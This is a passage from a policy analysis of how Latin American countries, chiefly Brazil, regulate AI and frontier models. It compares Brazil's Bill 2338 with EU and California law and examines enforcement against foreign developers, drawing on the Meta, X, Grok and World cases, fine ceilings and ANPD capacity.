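California's law could not have influenced most of these texts because the governor signed it in September 2025, nine months after Brazil's Senate voted and about three weeks after Peru published its regulation. But other US rules and proposals came earlier. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's legislature spent much of 2024 debating SB 1047. None of the Latin American texts in the table adopted the 10^26 threshold, a definition of catastrophe or a duty to publish a safety framework.

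In an April 2024 headline cited by Saverino and colleagues, the Brazilian Senate's news service described Gomes's proposal as aligned with European and US regulation. The proposal's section on general-purpose systems supports the claim about European regulation but not the one about US regulation.

Article 44 would create a public database of documents from impact assessments, which is the nearest equivalent to a published safety framework. But like the EU's database, it covers high-risk systems, so the developer of a frontier model would usually have nothing to put in it.

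Article 46 of Brazil's text gives whistleblowers some help by requiring the ANPD to accept anonymous complaints and keep the complainant's identity confidential. California goes further by forbidding retaliation against certain employees and requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an engineer at Boreal, the imaginary Canadian developer, told the ANPD that the company had hidden a failed safety test, the ANPD would have to keep the engineer's name confidential. But article 46 would not stop Boreal from dismissing the engineer if it found out who had complained.

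El Salvador may have come closest to a US approach, though that approach comes from trade policy. Its AI agency is not allowed to demand source code or model weights. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada similarly stops governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for selling software, but it lets regulators and courts demand the code for a specific investigation. El Salvador is not a party to the agreement, and the resemblance alone does not prove that its officials copied the idea.

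### What do studies of the "Brussels effect" show?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. This happens mainly when a company applies EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much, or when a foreign legislature copies the law. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* divides the idea further into four effects and gives Chile as an example of legislative copying.

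*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines earlier European laws to judge whether EU AI rules could spread abroad. It finds that many EU product safety rules did, including to South America. It notes that the evidence from data protection is harder to interpret, because some scholars attribute the spread of those rules to a Council of Europe treaty that influenced the EU. Similar wording in two laws may therefore come from a third text.

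Brazil's 2023 bill defined an AI system in terms close to the Council of the EU's 2022 wording, in which a system infers how to achieve a set of objectives using machine learning or logic. The Senate's 2024 definition resembles both the final EU act and the OECD definition on which the act drew, so here too, comparing the texts alone cannot show which of the two the senators used.

The broadest study of the region's bills is in Smart's *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* (2025). He mapped 77 AI measures in 11 countries, then examined 53 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru, recording each one's sponsor, language, treatment of rights and the environment, and progress. He found that they frequently copied from the EU act, UNESCO and the OECD, often with little adaptation to local institutions. He also found local ideas, such as Chile's attention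 to environmental harm and a group of bills against sexual deepfakes.

Smart's method is better suited to surveying political language than to finding borrowed clauses. He generally read bills as their sponsors first introduced them, with a cut-off in January 2025. He did not measure how much wording the bills shared with European texts or code how they treated general-purpose models. He is right that the Senate weakened the rights in Brazil's bill, but the bill keeps the right to contest decisions for high-risk systems, although he lists that right among the protections that legislators excluded or weakened.

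Saverino and colleagues compared AI laws and proposals across the region and studied Brazil and Chile more closely. Their table lists 14 initiatives in five other countries, of which one had become law and one had failed. They conclude that the first wave of proposals had not produced a comprehensive law like the EU's. They suggest that this is because the EU law depends on European institutions and because governments that hope AI will bring growth are reluctant to restrict it. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test them against others, such as crowded legislative agendas. They also finished most of their research before Peru issued its 2025 regulation, which bans some uses of AI and puts duties on others.

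Their account of Brazil describes the EU act as influencing the country before the act was approved, but it begins with bills from 2019 and 2020. Neither bill could have copied the act when first introduced, because the Commission did not publish its proposal until April 2021. The case for borrowing is much stronger for the 2022 jurists' draft and the section Gomes wrote in 2024.

More sceptical writers have reached similar conclusions about enacted law. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, names only Brazil and Canada as drafting frameworks similar to the EU's, and says Peru's two AI laws echo the EU framework. The Peruvian comparison is weak because one of those laws, according to Smart, concerns AI in consular services. IAPP's *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (2025) reports that practitioners at a 2025 conference also thought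 the region was unlikely to adopt EU-style rules.

These findings are compatible, because a legislature can borrow a great deal of European language and still fail to pass a law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) presents a rival theory, in which the EU act is one approach among several and governments learn from one another. Brazil's mixture of European and domestic rules partly fits this theory, but nobody ever enforced the European draft that Brazil's senators copied, so it had produced no results for them to learn from.

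### Did outside pressure change the texts?

Opponents of regulation gained an argument when the EU postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems, since a Latin American minister can reasonably ask why a poorer country should go first. This argument does not apply to frontier models, because the EU did not postpone its rules for them.

If the delays influenced any country, it was most likely Chile. The Kast government decided to replace the risk-based bill within weeks of the EU's amendments taking effect. But it cited the United States and Singapore as its models, and the change of government in March is enough to explain the decision.

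US pressure on Brazil has been more direct. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazil's treatment of US social media companies. The US trade representative then opened an investigation into digital trade, electronic payments and other subjects under Section 301, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. In August Trump threatened further tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory.

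The Senate's text was already seven months old, so none of this can have shaped it. Trade pressure may have made deputies more cautious about voting, but they have approved no changes that would show its effect. The payment rule for copyrighted works is the clause most exposed to a trade complaint, because American developers would pay and American authors might not benefit. If the rapporteur's report narrows that rule, trade pressure and lobbying by the same companies in Brasília will both be possible explanations.

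In a trade framework with the US announced in November 2025, Argentina promised not to discriminate against US digital services and to recognise US protection of personal data as adequate. A duty on frontier developers would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, and the American ones might call that discrimination. Argentina could answer that a compute threshold applies equally to every developer. The promise has not changed any AI bill so far, and President Milei opposed regulating AI anyway.

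Company lobbying is easier to document than its results. According to Brasil de Fato, one attempt to hold a committee vote on Brazil's bill failed because of technology companies, the national industry confederation and right-wing senators. The Senado Federal's official list of proceedings shows postponements but does not confirm the cause. The five speakers it lists for a September 2024 hearing on self-regulation included representatives of a Washington technology industry council and the industry confederation, as well as someone from a Washington policy centre.

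Brazil's final text allows companies to form self-regulatory associations, but the idea probably did not come from the hearing. Saverino and colleagues describe an earlier draft, apparently from mid-2024, that already included self-regulatory bodies. The accepted amendments are better evidence of who changed the text because the record links each one to a senator, though it does not show whether a company drafted the amendment first.

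## Could Latin American regulators enforce rules against foreign developers?

Brazil can probably enforce rules against a foreign developer that sells a service there, since its authorities have already made Meta and X change their conduct. Those authorities would find it harder to get internal test results from a company with no Brazilian office, and could do almost nothing about model weights that people have already downloaded. Smaller countries have similar legal tools but much less leverage. Regulators across the region also lack staff who can evaluate what a developer sends them.

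### What can a regulator reach?

A frontier developer's staff, computers and model weights are usually abroad. A Brazilian inspector cannot walk into a laboratory in San Francisco, and US courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. A regulator therefore has to work with whatever the company has, or wants, inside the country:

- Local offices. A subsidiary can receive orders, and a judge can freeze its bank accounts. Brazil's 2014 internet law makes a foreign company's local branch jointly liable for certain fines.
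- Fines. These work if the company has local assets or wants to keep doing business in the country.
- Suspension. A court can order internet providers and app stores to block a service. This also punishes its users, some of whom will get around the block.
- Duties on local deployers. A bank in São Paulo has to obey Brazilian law even if its supplier does not. A regulator could forbid banks to use a model whose developer won't share its test results, although the banks would bear much of the cost.
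- Court orders. Judges can add daily penalties to any of these measures, and often act faster than an agency can complete a case.

Suppose Boreal, a Canadian developer, sells access to its model from Toronto and has no Brazilian subsidiary. Brazil could still block Boreal's servers or tell Brazilian customers to stop using the model. If Boreal only published the model's weights for free download, Brazil would have no service to suspend or customers to instruct.

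### Orders to Meta, X and World

On 2 July 2024, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. It acted under the 2018 data protection law, objecting that users could not easily refuse and that Meta had not protected children's data well enough. Meta complied, and in mid-July it also switched off some generative AI features in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude data from under-18s' accounts.

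The ANPD won real changes from Meta in two months, but a dispute over dangerous capabilities would be harder. Meta had announced the practice in its privacy policy, so the agency needed no inside information. Data Privacy Brasil thinks the ANPD has not done enough about several companies that train on users' data by default, and wants the AI bill to give everyone a right to object.

Brazil used a much harsher measure against X the same year. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 while resisting Supreme Court orders to block user accounts. On 30 August, Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the network throughout Brazil. The court also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. X then appointed a legal representative, blocked the user accounts and paid R$28.6 million in fines, and the service returned on 8 October. The case concerned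 social media posts, but it shows that a company can return and comply even after closing its local office.

The closest case so far to regulating a general-purpose model involves Grok, X's chatbot. In early January 2026, users were making sexualised images of real women and children with it. According to a Brazilian government technical note, a complaint to the ANPD alleged that Grok edited other people's photographs without effective checks on consent, age or purpose. On 20 January, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and Senacon, the consumer protection agency, sent X a joint recommendation. They addressed it to X's Brazilian subsidiary, according to CADE Project's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*.

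Three Brazilian authorities gave X 30 days to set up procedures for finding and removing fake sexualized images generated with Grok. They also asked for an impact assessment of Grok's image generation and the immediate suspension of accounts that produced the images, according to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*. *Brazil issues recommendation for X to tackle fake sexualized content through Grok* (Barbosa and Romani, 2026) reports that the authorities reserved the right to take further measures if X refused.

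On 11 February, they found X's response insufficient, partly because the company had not provided evidence, and imposed additional obligations (Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*). They did not need to run technical tests to reject an unsupported claim. A regulator could likewise ask a developer for the test results behind its safety report and refuse to accept a summary.

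It is hard to tell how much Brazil's pressure achieved, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the EU was investigating, and X had announced limits on the feature in places where such images are illegal. The harm was also public, since victims and journalists could find the images on a social network. There would be no such public evidence if a chatbot privately helped someone grow a virus.

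The best comparison in the region is regulators' treatment of World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people's irises to prove they are human. In January 2025 Brazil's ANPD barred it from paying people for scans, and in October Colombia's Superintendency of Industry and Commerce ordered it to close its operations in the country permanently. World needs scanning devices in shops, which inspectors can find and shut down, but a company that sells access to a model over the internet has no equivalent devices.

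### Rules that already apply to chatbots in Brazil

Brazil has binding rules for some chatbots even though Bill 2338 has not passed. A 2025 law on children's online safety, in force since March 2026, covers digital services that are aimed at children or that children are likely to use. A general assistant that teenagers use for homework would be hard to exclude. The law sets duties on age checks, parental supervision and preventing harm to children. It also requires foreign providers to keep a legal representative in Brazil, which would solve part of the problem with Boreal if Boreal offered its assistant to the public.

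The ANPD enforces this law and is also monitoring how providers of AI-based applications comply with a 2026 decree. According to a Brazilian government document, it is checking their transparency, duty of care, default settings and management of "riscos sistêmicos" (systemic risks) to protect women and prevent the spread of intimate images without consent. The AI bill also uses this term, but these checks have a very different purpose from testing whether a model can help with a weapon.

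The Superior Electoral Court has gone further in regulating what chatbots may do. It banned campaign deepfakes in 2024, and in March 2026 it reportedly barred chatbots from recommending candidates, even if a user asks. Companies also had to explain how they would comply, and X (2026) submitted a plan describing technical and organisational measures to reduce risks to the election. The plan covers Grok as well as the social network.

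These plans are a useful precedent for frontier rules. A foreign company documented its chatbot's risks for a Brazilian authority, under a Brazilian deadline. Submitting the safety framework it already publishes in California would take the same company less work. But the electoral court had advantages that the ANPD lacks, including a fixed election date and judges who had recently shown they would suspend a service.

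### How large could the fines be?

Article 50 of Brazil's AI bill, in the committee text presented by Gomes, limits a fine "in total" to R$50 million per infringement. For companies, it then adds "ou de até 2%" (or up to 2%) of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. The "or" makes it unclear whether R$50 million caps the 2% or is an alternative to it.

Lawyers have described the limit both ways. Covington's *Key vote expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024), about the June draft, gives the maximum as R$50 million or 2% of revenue. Loeser e Hadad Advogados' *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024), published two days after the Senate vote, describes penalties of up to R$50 million, depending on the group's revenue. The table shows the difference, assuming the higher figure applies if the two are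 alternatives.

| Group's yearly revenue in Brazil | Maximum if R$50 million is a ceiling | Maximum if the higher limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| R$500 million | R$10 million | R$50 million |
| R$2.5 billion | R$50 million | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The ceiling is the better reading. The words "in total" suggest a single limit, and another paragraph of article 50 refers to "the total limit". Alves explains that Brazil's data protection law also caps fines at 2% of revenue, with a ceiling of R$50 million. The Senate bill Alves discusses would raise the percentage to 20 and lift that ceiling. However, officials edited the AI bill after the Senate vote, and deputies can still rewrite the sentence, so the "or" may change.

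Brazil's R$50 million ceiling is about $9 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune, which means it took in $9 million in a little over an hour. Under the EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover, a developer with revenue of $17 billion every quarter for a year would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion, more than 200 times the Brazilian ceiling.

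The limit on Brazilian fines applies to each infringement, so the ANPD might count a breach of each of the seven requirements in article 30 separately, which would raise the maximum to R$350 million. But the authorities must take into account penalties already imposed for the same act, and a court might treat the breaches as a single failure to prepare a file. The fine could also be smaller because the 2% applies to revenue "in Brazil". If Boreal billed its Brazilian customers from Toronto, it could argue that it had no revenue in Brazil.

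Suspension is therefore a more serious threat than fines. Article 50 lets the authorities suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently. They can also take preventive measures, including daily fines, before a case ends if they fear harm that would be hard to repair. The daily fines count towards the total limit. If the limit is R$50 million, a fine of R$1 million a day would reach it after 50 days, and the ANPD would then have to suspend the system or find another way to make the company comply.

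Brazil's 2014 internet law has a stronger formula for fines. It allows up to 10% of a group's Brazilian revenue for certain privacy breaches, with no fixed ceiling, so a group with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue could be fined up to R$1 billion. Deputies who want the AI bill to deter large developers could copy this formula.

### Who would do the work?

The ANPD is more independent than it used to be. It became a regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress confirmed the change in a law of February 2026. Five directors run it, and new appointees serve five-year terms. According to a Brazilian government document, it has autonomy over its decisions, administration and finances.

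The ANPD's staff has not kept pace with its responsibilities. Its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) says that the agency started with 36 posts and no permanent staff, and has relied mainly on people borrowed from other public bodies. The agency expected 213 temporary employees to arrive in 2026, on contracts of up to five years. The law also created 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists. The new staff must enforce the data protection and children's laws before they turn to AI, and the specialists' job title suggests that few of them will be biologists or experts in cyberattacks.

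The agency reports that its budget has grown, but in 2025 it carried out only about 35% of its planned purchases, against a target of at least 80%. It finished none of the regulations on its agenda, although it had aimed to publish two items that year.

The ANPD has also been slow to decide penalty cases. Those it decided in 2023 took an average of 474 days from the formal charge to a first decision. In 2024 the average rose to 609 days, partly because the agency was clearing old cases, and in 2025 it completed none. A frontier developer can replace its best model several times in 609 days. The Meta case suggests that the ANPD works much faster with preventive orders, so these would probably be the most effective way to enforce an AI law.

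Bill 2338 would also divide the work between the ANPD and the sector regulators. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, supports this decentralised arrangement. Data Privacy Brasil wants sector regulators to report their lists of high-risk systems to the ANPD and publish annual reports. This would at least show whether regulators were examining the underlying models.

The committee text established the SIA directly, but the version before the Chamber only authorises the executive to establish it ("é autorizado a estabelecer"), so a government could choose not to set it up. The change may have been meant to ease the constitutional problem of a senator giving tasks to federal agencies.

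The ANPD's audit power also has a gap. Article 49 of the committee text lets it audit high-risk systems and systems with significant legal effects, but does not mention general-purpose systems with systemic risk. The ANPD could rely on its full supervisory powers where no sector regulator exists, but a developer would reply that Congress wrote a specific rule on audits and left its product out.

No agency in the region appears able to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The technology unit of Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) published studies of neurotechnology and age checks in 2025, and has launched a trial scheme for AI projects that use personal data. This experience is useful, but testing a model for biological-weapons knowledge requires other specialists. Regulators in Chile and Peru would start with less experience.

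### Would developers delay or withhold their products?

Opponents of strict rules warn that companies will delay or withhold their products. The Meta case partly supports this warning. Meta brought its AI assistant to Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru in July 2024, but Brazilians had to wait until October. The delay of about eleven weeks was a real drawback for people who wanted the product, but Meta did launch it after changing how it treated users' data. Similarly, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority and restored it about four weeks later.

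These cases do not show that companies would accept every demand. The authorities asked for notices, forms, age checks and blocked accounts, all of which are easier than retraining a model. No authority told a developer to keep its best model off the market because of what the model could do. A company might well refuse such an order, or offer Brazil an older model.

A stronger objection is that small markets have no leverage. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and X had millions of users to lose there. But in a country as small as Uruguay, a threat to block a chatbot would worry local businesses more than the developer.

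But leverage also depends on how much it would cost the developer to comply. Suppose a developer makes $5 million a year in profit in a small country. It would leave rather than pay $10 million for new tests, but it has little reason to leave if it can comply for $50,000 by sending documents it has already prepared for the EU and translating a summary. It might still resist if it feared that 20 other governments would each ask for something slightly different. Small countries can reduce that fear by using the EU's or California's format. The threat of US tariffs is harder to deal with, because exporters who have nothing to do with AI would bear the cost.

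### Foreign evaluations and joint action

Relying on foreign evaluations would save the region most of the expense of testing. Article 34 of Brazil's committee text lets the authorities accredit international bodies to assess compliance and make agreements that help Brazil recognise foreign assessments. Article 49 lets the ANPD cooperate with foreign authorities and give approved institutions access to data for audits. A Brazilian university could therefore check a European evaluation and repeat only the parts whose results might differ in Portuguese.

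Unpublished results would be harder to obtain. The EU act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only if they have an agreement that protects it. Brazil would need to negotiate one, and the ANPD would need secure systems for the documents. European officials would have good reason to be careful, because a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals.

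Latin American authorities have also tried acting together. In May 2023, the Ibero-American data protection network, which includes Spain and Portugal, announced coordinated action on ChatGPT. The action does not appear to have led to a joint penalty, and the network has no power to impose one. Each member must apply its own country's law, and several of those laws do not clearly cover developers based abroad.

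A less ambitious arrangement could work sooner. The ANPD could request a developer's documents under Brazilian law and, with the developer's consent, share them with regulators in Chile, Colombia or Uruguay. The developer would answer one set of questions instead of four, and the smaller countries would benefit from Brazil's larger market. These countries would still depend on Brazil passing its bill and on the ANPD finding staff to review the answers.

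Neither approach would help much with open models unless regulators saw the evidence before release.
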